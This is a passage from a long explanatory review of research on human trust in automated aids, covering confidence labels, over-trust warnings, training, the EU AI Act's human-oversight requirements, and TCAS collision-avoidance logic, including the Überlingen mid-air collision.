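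Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, measured the recovery of trust through behaviour. They asked 89 people to estimate the percentage of each colour in a display, showed them a recommendation, let them revise the estimate and then revealed the answer. The advice was accurate at first, then poor, then as accurate as before. The last column below gives the approximate best weight to put on the advice, using the same formula for combining two independent estimates as for the pathologists.

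| Advice | Average error of advice | Error of first estimate | Error of final estimate | Weight of advice | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.75 | 3.06 | 1.58 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Poor | 5.00 | 2.91 | 2.75 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Accurate again | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.79 | 0.46 | 0.93 |

Trust recovered only partly, and this made people less accurate. Their final estimates were worse in the last phase than in the first, although their initial estimates had improved. But people gave good advice far too little weight even before it had failed, and this accounted for most of the lost accuracy. They came closest to the best weight when the advice was poor.

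*Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) describes a driving experiment in which trust grew, dropped sharply when the automation first failed, and then rose again by less than it had at the start. In the tally model, each success adds less to trust as experience builds up, so the second rise would be slower even for someone who gave failures no extra weight.

Trust does not always decline when an aid makes errors. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, trust fell over one series of cases and stayed fairly steady over another. The clinicians also rated wrong recommendations lower before learning of the errors, so they were judging each recommendation partly on its merits.

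### Settling into all-or-nothing habits

With practice, many people stop deciding case by case. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 students keep a drifting circle on a target while an aid checked photographs for threats. Students could check the photographs themselves, but they had to stop tracking the circle to do so. The aid was right 70% of the time when it raised an alarm and 84% of the time when it didn't.

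The researchers counted how often each student followed the aid without looking at the photographs. The table compares the first 25 trials with the last 25.

| Number of students, out of 41 | First quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Followed over 90% of alarms without looking | 4 | 16 |
| Followed under 10% of alarms without looking | 19 | 15 |
| Accepted silence without looking over 90% of the time | 8 | 20 |
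| Accepted silence without looking under 10% of the time | 9 | 6 |

By the end, 31 of the 41 students had an all-or-nothing response to alarms. Schuler and Yang say the low group discarded the aid, but the measure does not establish this, because a student who looked at the photographs after every alarm and then acted on most of the alarms would also score zero.

This split does not show in the group averages. Students followed 54% of alarms without looking in the last quarter, up from 29% in the first, and accepted silence without looking 65% of the time, up from 44%. Both rates moved towards the aid's actual accuracy, so the group as a whole seemed to be matching its behaviour to the aid's reliability, though most individual students were not.

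Following every alarm can be a better policy than matching, which means following alarms only as often as they are right. If alarms are right 70% of the time and a person has no other evidence, following them all gives the right response in 70% of cases. Following a random 70% of them gives the right response in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. Following alarms without checking them also leaves more attention for other work. As the experiment went on, the students' scores for tracking the circle rose by nearly a third, and their scores for detecting threats hardly changed.

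Always following or always ignoring an aid becomes dangerous when the aid's reliability changes. An operator who follows advice without checking it will notice a decline only through bad outcomes. If an early failure leads an operator to ignore the aid, they have little chance of noticing that it has improved, so the failure can have a lasting effect even on someone willing to update on new evidence.

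### Overreaction or reasonable update

A sharp fall in trust after one error may be an overreaction. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes a "perfect automation" schema, in which people expect machines to be flawless and so give their errors too much weight. An experiment by Andrew Prahl and Lyn Van Swol, reported in *Humans less likely to return to an automated advisor* (2016), fits this idea. Participants made 14 forecasts about hospital operating rooms with advice from either a computer or an experienced person, and the seventh piece of advice was bad. They quickly abandoned the computer but were much more forgiving of the person.

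Abandoning the computer after one error is hard to justify. Suppose someone starts with tallies of 1 for good advice and 1 for bad, which represent almost no prior knowledge, and then sees six pieces of good advice followed by one bad one. If good and bad advice carry equal weight, the error should lower trust from 88% to 78%. The task was unfamiliar, so few participants would have had a better source. But people may reasonably think that a computer's mistake, unlike a person's lapse, comes from a fault that will recur, and participants could not rule this out without knowing why the computer had failed.

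Love and colleagues suggest another reason why trust might fall faster than it rises. Someone who trusts an aid expects its advice to be close to the truth, so one large error contradicts that belief. Someone who distrusts it expects the advice to vary widely, and even a very erratic aid will sometimes be right. A single good answer is therefore weaker evidence for the aid than a single bad answer is against it.

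The size of the first drop in trust is poor evidence of overreaction, particularly in someone new to the aid. Stronger evidence would be trust that stays low after a long run of good advice, or that depends on things unrelated to accuracy. The picture experiment provides some evidence of such dependence, because people penalised the same error more when it led to a wrong final answer. The evidence on recovery is less clear. People gave the advice too little weight after it became reliable again, but an aid that has become unreliable once may do so again, and nobody had told them that this one wouldn't.

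A better test would vary how long the aid had worked before it failed. Participants who update reasonably and think the aid's reliability is fixed should give one error less weight after 50 successes than after five, but those who expect perfection might find the error more shocking after the longer record. The experimenter would also need to tell participants whether the aid could change, because otherwise a sudden failure after 50 successes might be a good reason to suspect that it had broken.

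## Showing operators when advice is doubtful

An operator who has used an aid for months may know roughly how often it is right, but not whether it is right this time. Designers can help by attaching a confidence rating to each message, showing the reasoning behind it, or warning operators who seem to trust the aid too much.

### What a confidence rating is for

Suppose an aid is right 75% of the time. Half of its messages are labeled "highly confident" and are right 90% of the time, while the other half are labeled "somewhat confident" and are right 60% of the time. Following wrong advice causes a loss of 100. Checking the advice catches 80% of errors, but the delay causes a loss of 15.

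Without labels, a check saves 0.25 × 0.8 × 100 = 20 on average and the delay takes away 15, so checking every message gains 5 per message. With labels, a check saves only 8 on a high-confidence message, which is less than the delay takes away, but 32 on a low-confidence one. An operator who checks only the low-confidence messages gains 17 on each. Because these are half of all messages, the gain is 8.5 per message overall, and the operator spends half as much time checking.

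The labels also help after the operator has acted. Suppose a bad sign is four times as likely after wrong advice as after right advice. Seeing it raises the chance that the advice was wrong to 73% for a low-confidence message, but only to 31% for a high-confidence one. If reversing right advice is as serious a mistake as keeping wrong advice, the operator should reverse the low-confidence advice at once, but wait for a second independent sign before reversing the high-confidence advice.

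This assumes the labels are accurate. If every message were right 75% of the time, whatever its label, the operator would skip half of the worthwhile checks and gain only 2.5 per message, less than with no labels. Overconfident labels also delay reversals. If "highly confident" messages were right only 60% of the time, an operator who saw one bad sign would put the chance of an error at 31% when it was 73%, and would keep following the advice. Labels that understate the aid's accuracy lead to wasted checks and hasty reversals.

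Tatasciore and colleagues point out that an aid's confidence can be wrong when the aid has missed information or has no access to it. Designers cannot easily prevent this, because an aid whose sensors miss a rainstorm will not lower its confidence to account for the rain.

### Two hundred missions with an imperfect aid

Tatasciore and colleagues tested confidence labels and displays of the aid's reasoning. They had 131 students choose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, on how much each factor mattered for the mission, and on conditions such as rain along the route. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Students had 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or pick the other vehicle, and then learned which was correct.

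On half of the missions, charts showed how the aid had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had included. If it had left out the rain, for example, the chart had no rain symbol. On the other half, students saw only the weight the aid gave each criterion. The aid also made harmless mistakes on 10% of the missions where its advice was right, so that students could not simply reject the advice whenever they spotted a mistake.

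The researchers showed confidence labels to 67 of the students and not to the other 64. The labels were truthful, and students learned in training that "highly confident" stood for 90% and "somewhat confident" for 60%.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, no charts | 85% | 72% |
| No labels, charts | 91% | 73% |
| Labels, no charts | 87% | 72% |
| Labels, charts | 91% | 73% |

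These rates imply overall accuracy of about 82% to 83% without the charts and 86.5% with them. Students also decided about a second faster with the charts, found the work less demanding and trusted the aid more.

However, nearly all of the improvement came from accepting more correct advice. Students rejected wrong advice about as often as before, even though the charts contained the evidence of each error. In an earlier study by Bhaskara and colleagues, which Tatasciore and colleagues summarise, people who saw more of the aid's reasoning rejected less of its wrong advice. Showing the reasoning can therefore help people make better use of a good aid, but it does not reliably help them catch its mistakes.

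The labels made no measurable difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust. Students did pay attention to them, though:

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| "Somewhat confident", no charts | 85% | 74% |
| "Highly confident", no charts | 89% | 62% |
| "Somewhat confident", charts | 89% | 75% |
| "Highly confident", charts | 93% | 67% |

When the aid was less confident, students rejected more of its advice, both right and wrong, and were no better at telling the two apart. The low-confidence label reduced their willingness to agree by a similar amount with or without charts. The researchers had thought the label might prompt students to study the charts when they were available, which should have helped them reject wrong advice and accept right advice. Students did take a little longer over low-confidence advice, so some may have looked harder without finding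 anything.

The labels could have improved accuracy only slightly in this task. In a rough signal detection calculation, someone with the students' sensitivity (d′ of about 2) who made the best possible decisions would be right about 87.1% of the time without labels and 88.7% with them. An experiment with about 65 students in each group could easily miss a gain that small. The result is therefore good evidence that these labels did not help much, but weak evidence against confidence ratings in general.

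### Graded alarms and numerical ratings

Other experiments on confidence information have had mixed results. Tatasciore and colleagues cite two by Wiczorek, Manzey and a colleague in which alarms with graded levels, such as "ok", "potentially too high" and "too high", led to better performance than alarms with only two states. They also cite two by Bartlett and McCarley in which people judged whether blue or orange dots dominated an image. The aid gave its certainty as a rating of signal strength, as odds such as 39:1, or as a percentage, but none of these formats improved people's use of its advice.

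Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that graded alarms helped because people in those experiments were doing a second task at the same time. A quick indication of which advice to check is more useful to someone who has little time for checking. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

Spain and Bliss used numerical ratings. Their 41 students saw each simulated radar image for one second, then saw the aid's confidence that it contained a target, which was 25%, 50% or 75%. These figures matched how often a target was present. With clear images, students reported a target 34%, 52% and 77% of the time respectively, close to the displayed figures. But they also reported more nonexistent targets as the aid's confidence rose, with a false-alarm rate of 26% at the lowest confidence and 63% at the highest.

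Spain and Bliss compare this to automation bias. But some increase in false alarms is reasonable, because someone with good reason to expect more targets should report one on weaker evidence. Judging by the study's averages, students were right about 70% of the time when the aid's confidence was 75%. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had reported a target in all of those images, so by this measure they gave the aid's rating too little weight.

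People may also interpret the same number differently depending on what they have heard about the aid. When the images were blurred and the rating was 50%, students reported a target 66% of the time if they were told the aid was highly advanced, and 53% if they were told it was obsolete. The rating was equally accurate in both cases.

### Why pilots may have benefited more

The instructor pilots in the icing experiment stalled less often when they could see the aid's confidence, but showing confidence did not improve the performance of the students working with uninhabited vehicles. The experiments differed in at least five ways that could explain the different results.

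| | Pilots | Students | Direct test of this difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence advice that was right | 25% | 60% | None known |
| Display | Trend over time | One of two labels | None known, though the dot experiments compared other formats |
| Experience | Flight instructors | 20 practice missions | None known |
| Other work | Flying the aircraft | None | None known, though graded alarms helped people with a second task |
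| After the first response | Could reverse it | Mission ended | None known |

Tatasciore and colleagues emphasise the accuracy of the low-confidence advice in the icing experiment. They report that it was right only 25% of the time, compared with 89% for high-confidence advice. At those rates, it made sense for the pilots to reject low-confidence advice, as they tended to do. If every message had been either high or low in confidence, and the aid was right 70% of the time overall, then following high-confidence advice and doing the opposite of low-confidence advice would have given the right response about 85% of the time, compared with 70% for following all the advice. This estimate is only approximate because the display also had a "variable" level.

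No such rule could help the students, because even the low-confidence advice they received was right more often than not. A student with no other evidence should have accepted every recommendation, with or without labels. This difference might be enough to explain the conflicting results.

The type of display could also matter, because a trend can show confidence falling while the pilot is acting on the advice, unlike a label that stays the same throughout a mission. The dot experiments do not show whether this matters, because the image did not change and people had nothing to reverse. Experience could make a confidence display more or less useful. Instructors know more about what else to check when the aid's confidence is low, but they also have less need for a display to recognize a difficult case.

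The chance to reverse a decision may be the most important difference. It can make labels useful even when they could not improve anyone's first choice. Suppose a person follows the advice in 200 messages, 100 with each of the students' two labels, and a bad sign then appears in 80% of the cases where the advice was wrong and 20% of the cases where it was right.

| | Advice wrong, bad sign | Advice right, bad sign |
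|---|---|---|
| "Somewhat confident" | 32 | 12 |
| "Highly confident" | 8 | 18 |
| Both together | 40 | 30 |

The advice is wrong in 40 of the 70 cases with a bad sign, so without labels the person does best to reverse every time. This corrects 40 actions and spoils 30, a net gain of 10. With labels, the person can reverse only the low-confidence advice, which corrects 32 actions and spoils 12, a net gain of 20. The labels therefore double the net gain from reversing, although they did not improve the first choice.

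The experiment with students could not detect a benefit like this because each mission ended once the student chose a vehicle. Researchers could test for it by letting the chosen vehicle set off, showing its fuel and progress, and allowing students to recall it. Until then, the experiment is weak evidence about whether confidence information helps people reverse their decisions.

### Warnings that appear only when trust seems too high

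A confidence rating that is always on the screen is easy to ignore and takes effort to monitor. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes in its review of earlier work that constant monitoring can add to workload.

 Some designers have therefore tried to show a warning only when the operator appears to need one.

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested this with an online drone simulator. Participants flew along a road and looked for potholes at a series of checkpoints. At each one, they could inspect a photograph themselves or leave it to the drone. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather, but its accuracy fell to 50% when a thunderstorm began after six checkpoints. An on-screen indicator showed the drop throughout.

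The system counted people as over-trusting if they chose the drone when they would have been more accurate themselves. If someone did this at least twice within three checkpoints, a warning appeared just after they clicked. Different groups received different warnings, and one group received none.

| Warning | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Accuracy, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
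| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

People who got no warning kept relying on the drone, even though they could see the storm and the reliability indicator. All four warnings led people to inspect more photographs by hand. The written message, "This choice might not be a good idea", was the most effective, perhaps because it referred to the choice the person had just made.

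The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but this is probably because each person completed only six checkpoints in the period analysed. People who inspected by hand in the storm were right about 86% of the time. Given how often each group inspected by hand, we would expect accuracy of about 58% with no warning and 73% with the written message, close to what the researchers found. The written message did significantly improve people's ability to tell roads with potholes from roads without.

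These results call for caution because the analysis covers only the 116 people, out of 194, who reached enough checkpoints in time. Some of the apparent over-trust may also have been a way to save time. The researchers estimated that inspecting all 22 required checkpoints by hand would have taken 550 seconds, and the limit was 510. Participants could still have inspected about 14 by hand, so time pressure does not fully explain their reliance on the drone.

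The method is also harder to apply outside a simulator. Okamura and Yamada controlled the weather and could safely assume that people would outperform the drone in the storm. A cockpit system would have to estimate its own accuracy and the pilot's in each situation. Okamura and Yamada also tested only over-trust, and they observed changes in people's later choices, not in actions already under way.

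Ding and colleagues ran into the estimation problem in CRiDiT, their system for tracking trust in a chatbot. CRiDiT took its initial estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness, 92.5%, from a general knowledge test unrelated to the users' tasks. As a result, it classified all 15 participants as under-trusting before they had used the chatbot. Its message for under-trusting users was that they could rely on the chatbot.

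When CRiDiT detected over-trust, it displayed a general reminder to verify the output. On its own, this reminder left the estimate of the user's trust unchanged in 21 of 26 cases. Skitka added a similar reminder, the word "Verify", to every directive, and it made no measurable difference. Okamura and Yamada's written message may have worked better because it concerned a particular choice and people had an obvious alternative.

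Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap between trust and trustworthiness in all six cases of over-trust where the researchers tried it. But the gap narrowed because the chatbot's trustworthiness score rose, not because users became more careful. In three of the six cases, the user's trust rose too. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show what effect the warnings or corrections had.

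*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes a virtual-reality cockpit in which pilots supervised an automated system during dogfights. An indicator showed whether the aircraft was on the offensive or the defensive, and some pilots wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. The system reassessed the situation several times a second, so Taylor recommends slowing the display to a speed people can follow. However, any delay in showing that the situation has worsened leaves pilots less time to reverse their response.

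### Training with the aid's doubts and errors

Training before they start work might also help people judge doubtful cases better. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed a cancerous type. They practised with feedback, then with predictions from an AI that was right 94% of the time, and then took a test without either. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. A second group saw corrected probabilities, and a third saw only the predicted cell type.

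Only the group that saw the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error, the average squared gap between their estimates and the actual frequencies, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. The novices were initially right about 70% of the time but gave near-certain answers for almost half the images. The corrected AI gave near-certain probabilities for more than 80% of the images, so it showed few uncertain ones.

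These people became less certain in general without learning which cells were difficult, and their accuracy improved by about as much as that of the other groups. The experiment also did not measure whether they followed good advice more often than bad. An operator deciding whether to act on a message needs to know the aid's true accuracy, because an overcautious rating would lead to needless checks and reversals. The study therefore recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and disclosing any altered version used for teaching.

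Trainers can also let people experience the aid's errors. In the space-capsule experiment, students who had received a wrong diagnosis early were much less likely to follow a later wrong one. This may work only if the practice errors are the same type as the later ones.

Encountering errors during normal use may do less. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies, only one of which, by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately introduced AI errors. In that study, people's trust fell modestly after the errors, and their reliance fell even less. A trainer who uses a questionnaire to check whether the lesson worked could therefore be misled.

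Training in which the aid is often wrong can also make people too sceptical. Suppose that a trainee sees ten messages, five of them wrong, and then starts work with an aid that is right 90% of the time. If the trainee gives every message equal weight, trust will take about 30 more messages to reach 80%. A pilot who rarely encounters ice might need years to see that many. Trainers should therefore explain that the aid's errors are much more common in training than in service.

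Learning to reject wrong advice also differs from learning to recover after following it. The space-capsule students practised rejecting it. To practise recovering, a trainee would have to act on wrong advice, see its effects and correct the action in time. The training would also need some cases where the right response is to carry on despite a worrying sign.

### The EU's requirement for human oversight

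The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, though this requirement does not apply yet. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* says overseers must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the system's output in any particular situation. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias and stop the system safely. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument about how much a provider must do.

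The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also weakened a duty relevant to training, so organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

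Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply directly to the group of products that includes aviation, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* instead requires EU aviation rules to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. An aircraft ice detector would therefore be subject to Article 14 only indirectly.

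A provider could satisfy the wording about overriding an output by adding a button, but the evidence suggests that a button alone would achieve little. Students in the uninhabited-vehicle study could reject any recommendation with one click, yet they accepted 27% of the wrong ones when the aid's reasoning was on the screen. Explaining automation bias helped Skitka's students somewhat, but they still followed many of the false directives.

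The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Working with a partner did not measurably help Skitka's students, but separate checks might do better if the second person does not know the first person's decision.

To reverse an action, an overseer needs permission, a control to press, a way to see that the action is failing, and enough time to correct it. A provider could test whether these conditions are met by having trained overseers act on a mixture of right and wrong outputs under realistic workloads, then recording how often they reverse each kind before it is too late. If they cannot finish a reversal in time, a clearer warning may save a few seconds. If that is not enough, the system would have to delay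 the action until someone has checked it, or the provider would have to accept that people can oversee only the first decision.

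## Collision avoidance: when pilots should reverse and when they should not

Nothing in an airliner's cockpit stops a pilot from rejecting a collision warning or abandoning the manoeuvre halfway through. But a pilot who does this alone can cause the collision, because the manoeuvre is coordinated with one for the other aircraft, whose crew may already be carrying it out.

### How TCAS chooses an escape

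The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, is an onboard computer that works independently of air traffic control. The FAA's guide to the system explains its logic. TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to track their distance, direction and altitude. It then estimates the time left until the two aircraft are closest:

time in seconds = 3,600 × distance in nautical miles / closing speed in knots.

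Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, TCAS issues a traffic advisory when about 48 seconds remain, if the aircraft are also close enough in height. The advisory tells the pilots to look for the other aircraft but not to manoeuvre. A resolution advisory follows at about 35 seconds and gives a command such as "climb, climb". At a closing speed of 710 knots, the aircraft are then just under seven nautical miles apart.

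TCAS chooses between up and down by projecting both manoeuvres forward and comparing the resulting vertical gaps. It normally picks the manoeuvre with the larger gap, but it avoids sending one aircraft through the other's altitude if it can get enough separation (600 feet at these heights) without doing so.

If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate by radio. The first to select a climb sends a message that restricts the other to descending, and they exchange such messages every second. If both select the same direction at the same time, the one with the higher identification number switches.

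TCAS keeps recalculating after the first advisory. It can strengthen a command, for example from a climb of 1,500 feet per minute to one of 2,500. It can also reverse a command, for example from a climb to a descent, by announcing "descend, descend now". Once the aircraft are moving apart, it announces "clear of conflict".

All these projections assume that the pilot begins the first manoeuvre within 5 seconds and responds to any later advisory within 2.5 seconds, which leaves no time for discussion. At 1,500 feet per minute, each second of delay reduces separation by 25 feet.

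### Why the opposite manoeuvre is worse than none

Suppose that two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, 35 seconds from collision, and that TCAS tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. If a crew responds exactly as TCAS assumes, its aircraft will have moved about 710 feet up or down by the time they meet. Ignoring any later advisories, the separation depends on both crews:

| What the crews do | Vertical separation when they meet |
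|---|---|
| Both follow their advisories | About 1,420 feet |
| One follows, the other stays level | About 710 feet |
| One follows, the other does the opposite of its advisory | None |

Doing the opposite of the advisory is worse than ignoring it, because it cancels the benefit of the other crew's manoeuvre. The table also shows that switching direction partway through is dangerous, because the pilot would be flying back towards the height that the other aircraft is using to escape.

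In the icing experiments, a wrong recovery affected only the pilot's own aircraft, and falling airspeed was fairly direct evidence that the recovery was failing. A pilot following TCAS has much weaker evidence about whether the advice is working. If the other aircraft still seems too close, the advice may be wrong, the other crew may be slow, or the manoeuvre may need a few more seconds. These explanations call for different responses, and the pilot usually cannot tell them apart in time. The harm from abandoning sound advice, which the earlier rule for when to reverse takes into account, is also much greater with TCAS, because reversing can turn a safe crossing into a collision.

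TCAS can still be wrong. It depends on the altitude the other aircraft reports, and it cannot detect aircraft without a working transponder. The FAA acknowledges that TCAS will cause some near-collisions, but cites safety studies in which the total number with TCAS was less than a tenth of the number without it.

Pilots may decline an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft or they can see the other aircraft well enough to be sure of missing it. Warnings about terrain and windshear take priority over TCAS. But the FAA still tells pilots not to manoeuvre in the opposite direction to an advisory. The normal reason to reverse is that TCAS itself has issued a reversal, because the computers have then changed the instructions for both aircraft.

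### The last 50 seconds at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on both aircraft. The official account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations while technicians modified the system, and the visual warning that would have alerted him to the conflict was off. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone him but could not get through.

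An instructor was in command of the Tupolev, and a commander under his supervision was flying it. A copilot with no assigned duties sat behind them. In the Boeing, the copilot had just left his seat to go to the lavatory.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic | TCAS announces traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the crew to descend | |
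| 36 | The crew start to descend; TCAS announces "climb, climb" | TCAS announces "descend, descend", and the captain starts down within about two seconds |
| 33 | The copilot points out the climb command; the instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 30 | The commander pulls the control column back, and the descent stops getting steeper | |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
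| 27 | The commander pushes the column forward again | |
| 22 | | TCAS announces "increase descent", and the captain complies |
| 13 | | The crew report a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS announces "increase climb"; the copilot repeats the command, but the descent continues | |
| 5 | The commander begins to pull back slightly | The copilot, back in his seat, urges the captain to descend |
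| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The controller's instruction came too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart, but the BFU concluded that it would still have prevented a collision if TCAS had not also acted. The TCAS commands would also have prevented one if both crews had followed them. The danger arose because one crew followed the controller while the other followed TCAS.

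The sequence in which the instructions arrived probably mattered a great deal. The Tupolev's crew had been watching the Boeing on their display and expected to have to avoid it. When the controller told them to descend, the instructor gave the order before the message had finished. TCAS issued the opposite instruction just as the descent was beginning. The investigators believe the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

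### Where the crews could still have revised

The best opportunity came 30 seconds before the collision, when the Tupolev's commander pulled the column back. This was six seconds after the climb command, only a second longer than the response time TCAS is designed for. He may have been responding late to the command or to the copilot's remark, although the BFU thinks he was only adjusting the rate of descent. Levelling off then would probably have prevented the collision, because the Boeing went on to descend more than 1,000 feet below its cruising altitude.

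A second later, the controller repeated his instruction, and the crew took this as confirmation. But he had no new information. He didn't know about the TCAS commands, and his radar screen didn't show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. He also told the crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was ahead to their left, so the instructor apparently searched the wrong part of the sky.

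If the commander had reacted to the final climb command within 2.5 seconds and pulled up as sharply as TCAS assumes, he would have had 5.5 seconds to change the aircraft's path. By a simple calculation, the Tupolev would then have been about 170 feet higher than in a steady descent. That might have been enough to avoid the collision, but it would have required an immediate response from a crew who had spent half a minute descending.

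The Boeing's captain could also have prevented the collision by levelling off or climbing, if he had known what the Tupolev would do. The investigators found that following the command to increase the descent reduced the height between the aircraft. But if he had climbed just as the Tupolev's crew decided to obey TCAS, both aircraft would have been climbing. The captain had followed his training. He probably did not take in the meaning of the controller's first radio instruction to the Tupolev, because it was ending just as his own TCAS command to descend began.

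The Tupolev's crew could not settle the matter by looking out of the window either. They had seen the Boeing's lights, but at night they had nothing to judge its height or path against. When they received the first TCAS instruction to climb, the Boeing looked about as large as an object 2.3 millimetres across seen from one metre away. Eight seconds before the collision, the equivalent size was still only about a centimetre. The Boeing then appeared to grow very quickly, but by that time a manoeuvre could achieve little.

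### New rules for pilots and controllers

The instructor's decision was wrong, but the rules had not made the right one clear. The Tupolev's operations manual prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS command, but it also described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. The crew had received TCAS training but had never practised in a simulator equipped with it. The Boeing's crew had, but their exercises did not include a controller contradicting TCAS.

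International guidance was also ambiguous. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) said that its procedures should not prevent pilots from using their best judgement to resolve a conflict. Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow resolution advisories even when a controller says otherwise, unless it is too dangerous to comply. ICAO changed its procedures in 2003 to give TCAS priority over a controller's conflicting instruction.

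This rule works because each crew can predict which instruction the other will follow, so TCAS does not need better judgement than a controller in general. A rule that always gave priority to the controller would also have prevented this collision if the Boeing's crew had waited for him, but he had not spoken to them and did not know that they were descending.

The FAA's guidance bars controllers from telling a crew to do anything that contradicts an advisory once the crew have reported that they are responding to it. This protects the crew only once the controller hears the report. The Boeing's crew reported 23 seconds after receiving their first command, partly because the radio frequency was busy, and the controller missed the report. The rule for pilots therefore has to work even when the controller does not know about the advisory.

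### A reversal that both crews receive

Both aircraft at Überlingen carried version 7.0 of TCAS, which could reverse its own commands. The Boeing's crew obeyed a command to descend, but the Tupolev's crew also descended, despite a command to climb. TCAS could have adapted by reversing both commands, so that the Boeing's crew heard a command to climb and the Tupolev's crew heard a command to descend, which they were already doing.

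According to the BFU, version 7.0 could issue a reversal only if:

- at least nine seconds had passed since the first advisory
- at least four seconds remained before the predicted collision
- the new direction would give more separation than the old one, and more than 100 feet
- the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.

The last condition was probably the main obstacle. The two aircraft had started at almost the same height and were descending at similar rates, so neither was clearly above the other. The conditions had the reasonable purpose of preventing frequent reversals, which would make pilots distrust the system, but they also prevented a reversal in one of the situations where it was most needed.

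The FAA also cites a 2001 near-collision in Japan that involved the same problem, with pilots manoeuvring against their advisory. Version 7.1, whose technical standard dates from 2008, added logic to recognise a "vertical chase", in which two aircraft climb or descend together with little height between them. It can then reverse the commands in cases where version 7.0 would not have.

A reversal by TCAS is safer than one a pilot decides on alone because the two aircraft's computers coordinate it, but it still depends on how the pilots respond. TCAS is designed for them to respond in half the time allowed for the first command, although they must now undo what they have just done. When both aircraft have TCAS, the system can issue only one reversal in response to a change in their paths. If a crew obey an advisory late, just as TCAS is reversing it, the system may be unable to issue a second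 reversal to correct the new conflict.

### How often pilots depart from advisories

*Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) cites a 1993 questionnaire study in which pilots reported deliberately not following 24.7% of TCAS commands. Some said they could see the other aircraft or had learned its intentions from the radio. The figure is a poor guide to how well crews comply today because it is old, relies on pilots' own reports, and would miss late responses and mistakes that pilots did not notice.

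In service, pilots often failed to follow two kinds of TCAS command, and the designers changed both. Early versions sometimes told a descending aircraft to climb, or a climbing one to descend. According to the FAA, pilots did not follow most of these commands. Many of the pilots were probably about to level off anyway. In version 7.0, if two aircraft are approaching each other vertically but are still well separated, TCAS first tells them to limit their vertical speed, and gives a stronger command only if that fails. Limiting vertical speed is a smaller change than reversing direction, and it fits what the pilots already intend to do.

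The other problem was the command "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which always meant to climb or descend more slowly. Some pilots increased their vertical speed instead, which brought the aircraft closer together. Version 7.1 replaced the command with "level off, level off". These pilots may have been trying to comply, so a count of opposite manoeuvres would not distinguish crews who rejected the advice from crews who misunderstood it.

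Pilots may also hesitate for reasons other than distrust of TCAS. FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation mentions reluctance to depart from a controller's clearance and fear of later scrutiny by the regulator. A clear rule that pilots must follow the advisory should help with these fears, which better displays will not remove.

False alerts can reduce compliance too. Wickens and Colcombe tested this in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* with student pilots who had to keep a cursor on target while watching for traffic conflicts. In one experiment, the alerting system made as many false alerts as misses. In another, it made four times as many false alerts. Compliance was lower with the second system, but the students' accuracy and performance on the cursor task were better.

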